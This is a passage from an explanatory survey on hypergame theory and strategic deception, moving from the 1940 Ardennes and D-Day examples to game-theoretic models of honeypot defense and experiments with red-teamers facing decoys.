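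In this game, Germany should attack through the Ardennes if France moves north, and in the north if France stays behind the line. France would rather move north against a northern attack and stay behind the line against an attack through the Ardennes. The best replies therefore cycle, as in the port game, and no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. A French command that knew the whole payoff table would have had to keep its deployment unpredictable.

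Fraser and Hipel used a looser test of stability than Nash's. An outcome is stable if every change that would help a player could be met with a reply that leaves that player worse off than before the change. Suppose France defends the line and Germany attacks through the Ardennes. Germany would prefer to switch to the north, but France could then move north too, leaving Germany with its 4th choice instead of its 3rd. The Ardennes attack is therefore stable against either French deployment, so the analysis allows two outcomes, only one of which occurred. Predicting that France would move north requires separately solving the game as France saw it.

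### What France overlooked and what Germany induced

In the model, France mistakenly dismisses the Ardennes without any prompting from Germany, which only has to notice the mistake and keep its own plan secret. In the actual campaign, Germany also invaded Belgium and the Netherlands. This set the French plan in motion and drew French and British forces north, but France had already dismissed the Ardennes. The model leaves out this invasion because it allows Germany only one point of attack.

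In the hypergame of D-Day that Brumley reproduces, by contrast, both sides knew all the options for invading or defending Normandy or Calais, but the Germans were wrong about what the Allies preferred. The Allies had deliberately misled them, for example by letting them learn that the Allies were buying maps of the Calais region. A deceiver who exploits an oversight doesn't need such measures, but has to find an oversight that happens to be useful.

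Hypergame theorists classify such errors by their content. According to *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015), a player may be wrong about the others' preferences, the actions available to them, or who is playing. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) also distinguishes leaving out something real from including something that does not exist. France made the first kind of error about the Ardennes, and the Germans made the second kind in 1944 when they counted an army group the Allies had invented.

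### Levels of hypergame

The level of a hypergame describes how much the players know about each other's pictures. Trencsenyi and colleagues define the levels as follows.

A level-0 hypergame is an ordinary game, in which all players share the same picture.

In a level-1 hypergame, each player has its own view of the game and assumes that the others share it. With two players, the hypergame is the pair (G₁, G₂), where G₁ is the game that player 1 sees and G₂ is the game that player 2 sees.

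In a level-2 hypergame, at least one player knows that the players' pictures of the game may differ. Each player has its own picture and a view of the other's, which makes four games for two players. In the case of France, only Germany's own picture includes the Ardennes. France's own picture, France's view of Germany's picture, and Germany's view of France's picture are all the same two-by-two table.

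Each further level adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs. Fraser and Hipel modeled D-Day at level 3 because the Germans also had a mistaken view of what the Allies thought. In that model, the Germans believed that the Allies expected Germany to defend Normandy and were therefore heading for Calais, so the Germans thought they had fooled the Allies.

### How a level-2 deceiver chooses its move

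A level-2 deceiver first solves the game as the target sees it to predict the target's move. It then picks its own best response to that move in the true game. In the 1940 case, solving the game as France saw it predicts that France will move north. Germany's best response in the full table is to attack through the Ardennes, which gives Germany its best outcome of the six.

The ranks don't show how much this was worth, so the example below assumes a zero-sum game with the following losses for France. It leaves out the direct attack on the Maginot Line because Germany never does well with it.

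| French loss | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|
| France defends the line | 10 | 6 |
| France moves north | 4 | 10 |

France, unaware of the second column, moves north expecting to lose 4, but loses 10. If both sides knew the whole table, France would defend the line with probability 0.6 and lose 7.6 on average, whichever attack Germany chose. The existence of the German option therefore accounts for 3.6 of the unexpected loss of 6, and French ignorance of it accounts for only 2.4.

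Germany gains this 2.4 only if it knows what France has overlooked. Suppose Germany wrongly believes that France knows the full table, and so plays its own equilibrium mixture, attacking in the north with probability 0.4 and through the Ardennes with probability 0.6. Against a French army that always moves north, Germany's expected payoff is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6, the same as against a fully informed opponent. A target's mistaken view of the game is harmless until an opponent learns of the mistake or happens to choose the right response.

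### A target that passes over its winning move

The tables above allow each side one choice. Researchers model conflicts that unfold move by move as games on graphs, in which the players move a token between positions. Labels mark the winning positions. A deceiver can mislead its opponent about where the labels are, as when a network defender gets an attacker to mistake a decoy for a real computer.

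*Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The deceiver wins if the token ever reaches position 5. The target tries to stop the deceiver from winning. It knows the positions and the permitted moves but believes the deceiver's goal is position 2.

At position 4, the target can move the token to 3 or 5. Moving to 3 wins, because the target can then keep the token away from 5 forever. But the target thinks the goal is 2, which the deceiver could reach directly from 3. It therefore believes that 3 loses and 5 is safe, so it moves to 5, and the deceiver wins immediately.

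The next table shows where the deceiver can force a win under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Positions from which the deceiver wins |
|---|---|
| The target knows the true goal | 5, 6, 7 |
| The target believes the goal is 2 and chooses the worst move for the deceiver among those it considers rational | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| The target has the same belief but sometimes makes each move that it considers rational | All positions that play can reach from the start |

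In the last row, the target at position 1 can move to 0 or to 4, and it thinks both are safe. If it moves to 0, play can return to 1, where it faces the same choice again. Each time, it has some chance of moving to 4, after which it loses. If this chance is 10 percent, the probability that the target still hasn't moved to 4 after 50 visits is 0.9 to the power 50, or about half a percent, and it keeps shrinking toward zero with more visits. In this sense the deceiver "wins with probability one," although nobody can say how many moves it will take.

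This result assumes that the target has some chance of making any move it considers rational. Kulkarni and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the target is indifferent between two moves that both lead to a win. But a program may break ties by a fixed rule. If it always moves the token to 0, the token goes back and forth between 0 and 1, and the deceiver never wins. The language models in Foster's experiments behaved much like such a program, nearly always picking the first action listed. The result also requires unlimited time, a deceiver that knows exactly which labels the target believes in, and a target that never learns the truth.

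Randomizing can protect a deceived attacker. In *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs*, Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study attackers who try to reach a real target while a defender misleads them with traps and fake targets. They prove that deception helps the defender more against attackers who always take the quickest route to an apparent win than against attackers who randomize. The defender can reliably send the first kind into a decoy, but the second kind may wander past it. Randomizing hurts the deceived defender in the earlier example, because that defender has to avoid the bad move every time and will eventually make it if it randomizes.

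### Staying inside the target's picture

A deceiver can reveal the deception by its own moves. At position 3 in the eight-position game, the deceiver can move to 2, which the target wrongly believes is the goal, or to 4. If it moved to 4, the target would see a rational opponent pass up a win, conclude that its belief about the goal was wrong, and move back to 3. Moving to 4 looks attractive only if one assumes that the target would keep its false belief and move to 5.

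Kulkarni and colleagues therefore require the deceiver to be stealthy. Until the deceiver reaches a position from which it could win even against an informed opponent, it may make only moves that would be rational in the game as the target understands it. In the example, this rules out the move from 3 to 4, and the deceiver can't win from position 3.

The constraint applies only where the target thinks the deceiver is winning. If the target thinks the deceiver has already lost, all of the deceiver's moves look equally reasonable, so the deceiver has the most freedom while it appears to be losing.

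Even with this constraint, deception can help considerably. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2020) models a network of six computers, one of which is a decoy. The attacker wants to break into two particular machines without touching the decoy, and the defender can temporarily switch off some services. If the attacker knows which machine is the decoy, the defender can guarantee security from 131 states of the network. If the attacker doesn't know, that number rises 47 percent, to 193. At the start of the game, the attacker thinks it can force a win, but the defender has a strategy that prevents it. The count weights all states equally, so it doesn't show how much deception lowers the chance of a successful attack in practice.

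A model with hidden moves fits the Ardennes attack more closely. In *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021), the deceiver has moves that the target doesn't know about, and the target learns of each one when the deceiver first uses it. The target may also infer other moves. For example, someone who sees an opponent jump five stairs can infer that the opponent can also jump three or four. The deceiver must therefore save its hidden move for a position where it wins outright. If Germany had tested the Ardennes route with a smaller attack, France would have added the route to the German moves it considered possible.

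Kulkarni and Fu prove that hidden moves can help a deceiver that only needs to win with probability one, but never one that must win against every response the target might consider rational. A target that underestimates its opponent considers too many of its own moves safe, but the truly safe moves are still among them, so it may pick one by luck. In the example with the false goal, by contrast, the target wrongly rejected its only safe move.

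The French case seems to contradict this result, since a hidden option led France to reject the deployment that would have done better against an attack through the Ardennes. But in these graph games, the only outcomes are winning and losing. France ranked its outcomes more finely, and in the game it perceived, defending the line was clearly worse than moving north. A target that cares about the size of its losses can therefore be easier to predict than one that cares only about winning.

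### Honey-X: falsifying the table of losses

*A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) lets the deceiver design the target's false picture of the game, which in the examples so far was fixed before the deceiver chose its moves. "Honey-X" is a general term for honeypots and similar decoys. The deceiver knows the true payoff table of a zero-sum game and shows the target an altered one. The target then plays an equilibrium strategy for the altered table, but the true table determines the result.

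Two conditions keep the deception plausible. For each action open to the target, the deceiver's changes to the payoffs may add up to no more than a fixed amount. The deceiver must also announce a strategy that would be rational in the false table, since any other announcement would look suspicious, but it doesn't have to follow that strategy.

The port game shows how much such a deceiver can achieve. With the true losses of 6 for North and 3 for South, the planner guards North two-thirds of the time and loses 2 on average. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 3 and alters two entries:

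| Planner's loss | Attacker lands at North | Attacker lands at South |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve at North | Shown as 3 (really 0) | 3 |
| Reserve at South | Shown as 3 (really 6) | 0 |

The planner now thinks it will lose 3 if the attacker lands at North, whether or not it guards the port. Guarding North looks pointless, so the planner sends the reserve to South. The attacker lands unopposed at North and wins 6.

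The attacker gains much less with a smaller budget. With a budget of 1, the attacker's best choice is to make North appear worth 5 and South worth 4. The planner then guards North five-ninths of the time, so the attacker wins 6 × 4/9 = 2.67 on average by landing there.

| Attacker's budget | Planner's average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 3.33 |
| Just under 3 | Almost 4 |
| 3 | 6 |

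The jump at the end occurs because the planner stops randomizing. Poston (2015), in *Generation of Strategies for Environmental Deception in Two-Player Normal-Form Games*, studied a similar problem with three actions per side and called such points "knife edges," where a tiny change in the table changes the equilibrium dramatically. The same deception can have very different effects in two games with almost identical payoffs, so a deceiver can't safely reuse a plan that worked in a similar game. Poston found that the gain depended on the type of game as well as on the size of the permitted changes.

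In the Honey-X paper, Gould and Vamvoudakis consider a wary target that knows the table may be false, knows the deceiver's budget, and prepares for the worst case. They prove that this target, surprisingly, plays exactly like one that trusts the table. For any mixture it chooses, its worst-case loss is the loss shown in the table plus the deceiver's full budget. Because the budget is the same for every mixture, the mixture that minimizes the loss in the table also minimizes the worst-case loss. Suspicion can therefore help a planner only if it has another source of information about its losses, such as independent knowledge of what North is worth.

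The deceiver has to predict how the target will respond. If it wants a guarantee against every possible response, it gains nothing from the false table, because the target might choose the right strategy by accident. Gould and Vamvoudakis also assume that a target with several equally good strategies picks the one that suits the deceiver. In the port example, this assumption is harmless because guarding South is never worse in the false table and is better if the attacker lands there.

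Three ways of choosing the false table were tested on 100 random games with five actions per side. The deceiver's average gain grew with the budget under all three. An exact method gained the most, but its running time rose too quickly with the size of the game to be practical for large ones. A faster approximate method gained less but still improved on honest play. The third method, a cautious version of the second, counts only the gain the deceiver can be sure of, and it made the most difference when the budget was small. The tests used random tables and a simulated target that follows the assumed rule, so they show that the methods work as designed but don't measure how well people or programs would resist them.

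### Is a hypergame just a Bayesian game?

A skeptic can model the fall of France without a hypergame. Suppose Germany has two possible types, one that can attack through the Ardennes and one that can't. France gives the first type a probability of zero, and Germany knows this. France then maximizes its expected payoff, moves north and loses, as it does in the hypergame. On this view, a hypergame is a Bayesian game with unusual priors, and the new terms don't improve the prediction. Neither model answers the important question of why France dismissed the Ardennes. Without that explanation, an analyst can choose the target's beliefs after the event and make almost any defeat look rational.

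One reply is that hypergames can describe a player who has never thought of a possibility. The usual method for Bayesian games, which John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, assumes that the set of possible types is common knowledge, and Kulkarni and Fu point out that hypergames drop this assumption. This matters when something happens that the target had given a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule does not define how the target should update its beliefs in that case, but a hypergame can include a separate rule for how the target revises its view of the game. Hypergames are also easier to solve, because the analyst examines only a few perceived games instead of the best responses to every belief a player might hold.

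Bennett replied that real players are not Bayesian and don't work out their opponents' preferences by assigning probabilities. Brumley cites other critics of the Bayesian approach, who add that such probabilities are subjective and that a poor choice makes the model highly inaccurate. Their argument is weaker, because the rankings in a hypergame are subjective too. The two tables for France even differ on French preferences. If France moves north, it prefers a German attack in the north to one on the Maginot Line in the first table, but the reverse in the second. The predicted French move is the same with either table.

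The French case partly supports the skeptic, because France had considered a German attack through the Ardennes and dismissed it. With the illustrative losses above, France should have moved north as long as it thought an Ardennes attack was less than 60 percent likely. At 30 percent, moving north has an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, compared with 8.8 for defending the line. A French command that took the danger seriously but misjudged the odds would have made the same move, so we can't infer from the outcome alone that France had overlooked the option.

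The complaint about hindsight is more serious. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that hypergame theory began as a way to analyze conflicts after they ended. In the 49 studies they reviewed, practical applications often simplified the theory considerably. A fair test would first record how the target sees the conflict and then predict its move. This is difficult with a general staff, but easier with a planning program whose list of enemy options can be inspected.

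### A flawless optimizer with a wrong picture

A planner that understands the game can limit its loss by ignoring its evidence. In a hypergame, this precaution can give no protection even when the planner carries it out correctly, because the planner calculates it from the wrong game. The planner can then lose as much as its chosen action allows in the true game.

Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate a missing option with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has never heard of scissors. This player knows only that paper beats rock and ties with paper, so paper seems both the safest and the best choice. The opponent plays scissors and wins. A player who knew all three options could break even on average by choosing among them at random, but this one sees no reason to randomize.

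A less careful optimizer might do better. If France had decided by tossing a coin, it would have lost 8 on average to an attack through the Ardennes instead of 10. In the game France believed it was playing, this would have been a mistake, with an expected loss of 7 against an attack in the north instead of 4. More computing power would only have made France more certain of its choice and easier for the deceiver to predict.

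Such a planner also has no reason to discount its evidence. If it sees few German troops opposite the Maginot Line, it infers an attack in the north, which is a valid inference given that its picture contains no other explanation. Better reconnaissance of the places it already watches would strengthen this conclusion. To correct the mistake, the planner needs an observation that doesn't fit its picture, such as German tanks in the Ardennes, and enough time to act on it.

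## Networks defended with honeypots

A honeypot is a fake computer system that a defender places in a network to attract, delay or expose an intruder. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so any activity on it suggests a break-in. In the hypergame models of network defense, the attacker mistakes a decoy for a real machine because it doesn't consider that the network might contain decoys. A competent intruder knows that honeypots exist and may even know how common they are, but it doesn't know which machines are fake. Against such an intruder, the defender has to work out how many honeypots it needs, how to disguise them and where to put them.

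### Counting decoys

Suppose an intruder gains 10 by breaking into a real server and loses 5 by breaking into a honeypot, because it reveals its methods there. If all the machines look alike and a share h of them is fake, its expected payoff from attacking one is

10(1 − h) − 5h = 10 − 15h.

An intruder's expected gain from attacking falls to zero when two-thirds of the servers are decoys. The defender therefore needs two decoys for every real server, assuming that an intruder with nothing to gain stays away.

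Suppose the intruder now has a test that flags 80 percent of decoys and, by mistake, 5 percent of real servers. The intruder attacks only the machines that pass. For each real server in the network, it expects to gain 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and for each decoy, it expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1. The defender now needs 9.5 decoys per real server to offset the intruder's expected gain. If the defender kept only two, a machine that passed would be real 70 percent of the time.

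The general formula is

decoys per real server = (gain / loss) × (1 − false alarm rate) / (1 − detection rate).

| Share of decoys that the test flags | Decoys needed per real server | Share of the network that is fake |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 80% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 90% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 190 | 99.5% |

The defender's cost thus depends on how well the intruder can test for decoys. If a decoy costs 1 and the loss of a server costs the defender 10, deterrence is well worth the money against an intruder without a test, barely worthwhile against the 80 percent test, and a waste of money against the 90 percent test. Better disguises reduce the number of decoys needed, but Durkota, Lisý and colleagues point out that believable honeypots are expensive to set up and maintain.

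### Disguises that carry no information

A defender can disguise a honeypot as a real server or a real server as a honeypot. *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) includes both disguises in a signaling game. The defender, who knows which machines are real, moves first and chooses how each one looks. The attacker sees only the appearance, draws inferences from it, and then attacks, withdraws or tests the machine before deciding whether to attack.

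Game theorists classify the equilibria of such games by how much the sender's behavior reveals. In a separating equilibrium, real servers and honeypots look different, so the attacker can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they look the same, and the attacker has to rely on how common each kind is. In a partially separating equilibrium, their appearance is informative but not conclusive.

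Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, solve a version of this game without the option of testing. They use these payoffs:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real server | Attacker 15, defender −10 | Attacker 0, defender 1 |
| Honeypot | Attacker −22, defender 5 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

This game has no separating equilibrium because, if a machine's appearance revealed whether it was a honeypot, the defender would have a reason to change that appearance. The same is true of the announcements in the D-Day game. In the pooling equilibria, the attacker ignores appearances. It attacks every machine if honeypots make up less than 15/37 (about 40.5 percent) of the network, and none if they make up more.

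A small change in the number of honeypots can therefore greatly change the defender's payoff. With 40 percent honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and the defender's average payoff per machine is −4. With 41 percent, the attacker withdraws and the defender gets 0.59, while the attacker's own payoff falls only from 0.2 to 0. Pawlick and Zhu warn that it is dangerous to add only enough honeypots to reach this threshold, because a malicious attacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one. At 41 percent, attacking everything would lower the attacker's payoff by 0.17 per machine and the defender's by 4.44, compared with withdrawing.

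### Deception that leaks evidence

Disguises are seldom perfect. Honeypots often run on virtual machines, which an attacker can detect by timing certain instructions that take longer on them than on physical machines. The commercial program Honeypot Hunter checks whether a supposed proxy server, which should relay traffic, can connect back to a mail server on the attacker's computer. Pawlick and Zhu therefore add a detector to their game. It raises an alarm with a high probability if a machine is disguised and with a lower probability if it isn't, and both sides know these probabilities.

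Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, work out the equilibria of this game. In their main example, real servers normally look busy and honeypots look idle. The detector catches 90 percent of disguised machines and raises false alarms on 30 percent of the others. If 28 percent of the machines are honeypots, the defender simulates activity on about half of the honeypots and makes 9 percent of the real servers look idle.

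The attacker trusts a machine's appearance unless there is an alarm, in which case it assumes the opposite five times out of six. An undisguised real server avoids an alarm 70 percent of the time, and the attacker then attacks it. The attacker also attacks in one-sixth of the remaining 30 percent of cases, for a total of 75 percent. A disguised real server sets off the alarm 90 percent of the time, and the attacker attacks in five-sixths of those cases, which is also 75 percent. By the same arithmetic, it attacks a quarter of the honeypots, disguised or not.

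The defender's choice of disguises therefore can't affect this attacker's average payoff. Like the coin toss in the three-unit sensor game, the strategy protects even an attacker who misjudges how often the defender deceives, but the attacker does have to know the detector's error rates.

The next table applies this solution to the payoffs above.

| Honeypots in the network | Defender, no detector | Defender, with detector | Attacker, no detector | Attacker, with detector |
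|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5 | −8.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 28% | −5.8 | −4.9 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 41% | 0.6 | −3.8 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The detector raises the share of honeypots needed for full deterrence from 41 percent to just over 67 percent. This is an increase from about 0.7 to about 2 honeypots per real server.

When honeypots make up 28 percent of the machines, however, the detector helps both sides. Without it, the attacker would attack every machine, but with it the attacker spares a quarter of the real servers. The defender gains more from this than it loses by observing fewer attacks on honeypots. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks. This advice suits a defender that can't afford many honeypots, but one that can raise their share above 41 percent would much rather face an attacker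 without a detector.

The detector's error rates also determine which disguise requires fewer honeypots. To deter all attacks with 67 percent honeypots, the defender has to make every machine look like a honeypot. An alarm then points to a disguised real server, so the attacker considers attacking the machines that trigger one. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 per real server and its expected loss is 0.3 × 22 = 6.6 per honeypot, so about two honeypots offset the gain from each server. If the defender made every machine look real instead, the attacker would consider the machines that don't trigger an alarm. Its expected gain would be 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 per server and its expected loss 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 per honeypot, so the defender would need almost five honeypots per server.

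Disguising honeypots as servers takes fewer honeypots, however, against the test in the opening example, which misses 20 percent of disguises but raises few false alarms. It takes 9.5 honeypots per server, while disguising servers as honeypots would take 32 if the test caught that disguise equally often. The defender should disguise its servers when false alarms are more common than missed disguises, and its honeypots when misses are more common.

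### The best share of honeypots

A company can't make a busy server look idle if people have to work on it. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that real machines look busy a fixed share of the time. The defender controls only the honeypots, choosing how many to add and how often each should look busy. Making a honeypot look busy costs extra.

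The attacker's behavior changes at two thresholds in the share of machines that are honeypots. Below the lower threshold, it attacks every machine. Above the lower threshold, it leaves some busy machines alone, and above the upper one, it attacks only some of the busy machines and none of the quiet ones. Between thresholds, extra honeypots don't change how often the attacker strikes a busy or a quiet machine. As long as the attacks that honeypots record are worth more than the honeypots cost, the defender should keep adding them until it reaches the next threshold. Above the upper threshold, the recorded attacks are no longer worth the cost, so the best share is always at one of the two thresholds.

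In one worked case, real machines look busy half the time, and the best share of honeypots is about 28 percent. The attacker then attacks 80 percent of the machines that look busy and none that look quiet, and the defender's loss per real machine falls from 30 without honeypots to 17.9. In another case, real machines look busy 85 percent of the time, and the best share is only about 19 percent. The attacker still attacks every machine, but the loss falls from 37 to 33.5 because the defender learns from the attacks on honeypots.

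The study also simulates players who learn by responding to each other's past behavior. They reach the equilibrium if the defender keeps the share slightly away from the threshold, but in the first case this took about 10,000 rounds, and an intruder who breaks into a network only once cannot learn this way.

### Choosing where to put them

The models so far treat the machines within each type as interchangeable. When some servers matter more than others, the defender must also decide where to put its few honeypots. *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks* (Pibil, Lisy and colleagues, 2012) studies how to use honeypots to deceive and delay attackers as much as possible. Its model is zero-sum and treats an attack as a single step. Durkota and colleagues model attacks in more detail with attack graphs, which map the sequences of steps an intruder could take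 through a network.

Many placement models are Stackelberg games. The defender commits to probabilities for placing its honeypots, and the attacker sees these probabilities but not the actual placement. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, explain that modelers make the defender the leader to prepare for the worst case, an attacker that observes the defenses before acting. This avoids Hespanha's objection to Stackelberg models, since the defender assumes the attacker will learn the probabilities anyway and doesn't need the attacker to trust an announcement.

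*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) extends the approach to several simultaneous attackers with different skills and targets. Each time the defender detects an attacker's move, it updates its estimate of what that attacker wants and repositions its honeypots. In simulated networks of up to 500 machines, attacks stopped succeeding within a few rounds.

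A small example shows how commitment works and how it can fail. A defender can place its one honeypot in front of server A or server B. The defender loses 10 if the attacker compromises A and 4 if it compromises B. The attacker values the servers equally and must attack one of them. It gains 1 if that server is unprotected and loses 1 if it meets the honeypot.

The defender wants the attacker to choose B. If it protects A exactly half the time, the attacker is indifferent between the two. The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is better for the defender. The attacker then chooses B, and the defender loses 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average. But if the attacker tosses a coin, the defender loses 5 when the attacker chooses A and 2 when the attacker chooses B, an average of 3.5.

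Against a perfect optimizer, the defender can easily avoid this risk. If it protects A 51 percent of the time, the attacker strictly prefers B, and the defender's loss rises only to 2.04. This fails if the attacker makes mistakes, because such a small difference between A and B hardly affects its choice.

### Replacing the perfect optimizer

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, examine what happens when the attacker follows quantal response, the error-prone choice rule that weakened the patrol's warnings. The probability that it attacks target j is

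P(j) = exp(λU_j) / Σ exp(λU_k),

where U_j is the attacker's expected payoff from that target and the sum runs over all targets. The parameter λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect optimizer. A defender that plans for such an attacker has to give it a clear reason to prefer one target to another. In the two-server example, the best plans are:

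| Attacker's rationality, λ | How often the defender should protect A | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | Always | 2.0 |
| 1 | 72% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 66% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 58% | 2.4 |
| Perfect optimizer | Just over 50% | 2.0 |

A defender that kept to the even split would lose 3.5 in every row except the last, because a quantal attacker always divides its attacks equally between tied targets.

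Rahman and colleagues computed such plans for networks of 8 and 16 machines. They based the payoffs on public severity scores for eight real vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging program. The attackers were simulated, not real.

Ties are common in these networks because the larger one contains copies of the same servers, as real networks do. The Stackelberg solution also creates ties by adding protection to the most attractive targets until they are no better than the next ones. In one 16-machine game, it left three Log4Shell servers and two network gateways exactly tied. The defender expected to lose 76.9, assuming the attacker would choose the tied target that was best for the defender, but lost about 77.4 against quantal attackers. The quantal plan protected the same five machines in slightly different proportions, so its advantage came from how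 it handled the tie.

In their main test, Rahman and colleagues examined what happens if the defender misjudges λ, combining six assumed values with six true values in each of four games, for 144 scenarios. The quantal plan did better than the Stackelberg plan in all of them. In the game with the five-way tie, however, its advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, or less than 1 percent. The advantage was much larger where the tied targets differed more in value to the defender. With an older version of the severity scores, the Stackelberg plan for the same network left nine targets tied, with losses ranging from 63 to 92. The defender expected to lose 63 but lost about 80. With the quantal plan for λ = 2, the defender lost 65.5 against the attacker that plan was designed for.

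The study's headline gains of 46 to 175 percent come from a different test, which varied the payoffs and costs of the 16-machine game across 25 settings. The quantal plan won in every setting. The test includes the capture and escape payoffs used in the 144 scenarios, but it shows gains of at least 73 percent at those payoffs, which is hard to reconcile with the scenarios' results. The study rescaled the payoffs separately for each setting and reports only percentages, which can be very large when the baseline is close to zero. The consistent direction of the result is more convincing than its size, and Rahman and colleagues describe the absolute margins as modest.

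The tests also included attackers that don't follow quantal response. A single quantal plan, designed for λ = 2, beat the Stackelberg plan against 12 of 18 simulated attackers. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker that settled near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. It did worse than the Stackelberg plan by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four attackers that concentrated on the single best target and broke ties as the Stackelberg plan assumed. Planning for mistakes therefore gives the defender some protection against imperfect attackers, with only a small loss if the attacker optimizes perfectly.

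The defender lost the most to a moderately rational attacker. In an 8-machine game, the defender's best plan lost 51.2 against an attacker with λ = 0.5, compared with 47.3 against a nearly random one (λ = 0.1) and 48.9 against a perfect optimizer. The two-server example shows the same pattern, with the largest loss near λ = 1. A nearly random attacker wastes many of its attacks, and the defender can steer a perfect optimizer with a tiny difference in payoffs. A moderately rational attacker finds valuable targets fairly often, and the defender must distort its defenses considerably to draw it away.

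## Experiments with human and AI attackers facing decoys

The honeypot models, including Rahman and colleagues' version with error-prone attackers, are based on assumed or simulated behavior. Other researchers have tested decoys on professional hackers and AI agents, and some varied what the attackers knew about the deception.

### Professional hackers on a network with decoys

The largest experiment with people is the Tularosa study. Its design paper, *The Tularosa Study*, describes a two-day exercise for more than 130 red-teamers, professionals who attack networks to test their defenses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a full-day attack by 123 of them on a simulated company network.

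Each participant worked alone on an identical copy of the network, which had 50 real computers. About half the participants also faced 50 decoys, which looked like real machines in a scan but resisted every attack. Some participants in each group read a warning that there might be deception on the network. The last column of the table shows the number of alerts from attempts to use one well-known exploit against real machines.

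| Condition | Participants | Successful exploits reported, average | Exploit alerts on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes. Six of them stole valuable files, compared with 13 of those on networks without decoys, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The decoys also worked well as alarms, since every participant who faced them triggered one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

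On several measures, the participants who faced decoys and were warned about them made the least progress. They set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who faced decoys without a warning. These results are harder to reconcile with the models, in which a true warning can't hurt a rational attacker. Some participants seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." That participant was the only one in the study to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys.

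Slower progress can be rational. In the honeypot models, a well-informed attacker leaves suspicious machines alone, and the participants were instructed to act as spies with a reason to avoid notice. Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned, which fits this reading. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of obstructed progress, but it could equally mean that the warning helped the participants. However, the warned participants set off far more decoy alarms overall, an average of 19,668 against 12,090, which would be unexpected from cautious attackers.

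A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on performance, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites the study as evidence that awareness alone slows attackers, a stronger claim than the study's results support.

The study compared the groups on many measures and mostly reported the significant differences, so the consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single figure. A Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, reanalyzed the network traffic and also found decoys more effective when attackers knew of them, but it used the same participants. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) also reports that red-teamers who believed deception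 was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. In a separate controlled trial, *The Moonraker Study* (2020), deception on individual computers kept participants from completing a data theft.

The participants had one day for a task that more than half of them said would normally take at least a week, and nobody faced real consequences for getting caught. The decoys were also simpler than many commercial ones, so better decoys might have had a larger effect.

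### Distraction from a real weakness

A decoy can also help by drawing attention away from a real weakness. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a questionnaire. Its 47 participants (35 security professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions) read material that an intruder might see, such as file lists and web server responses. They marked the lines they would attack and the lines they would avoid as traps.

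To measure distraction, Kahlhofer and colleagues showed the same people a real weakness with and without an added decoy line. The decoy reduced the share who marked the real weakness by 22 percent on average. The average covers five kinds of decoy, but only two had a significant effect individually, with reductions of 32 and 27 percent.

All the participants knew that some of the material was deceptive, but they marked traps for attack in 37 percent of their answers and recognized them in only 15 percent. They also saw traps in 9 percent of the harmless examples, so they detected traps only slightly better than chance.

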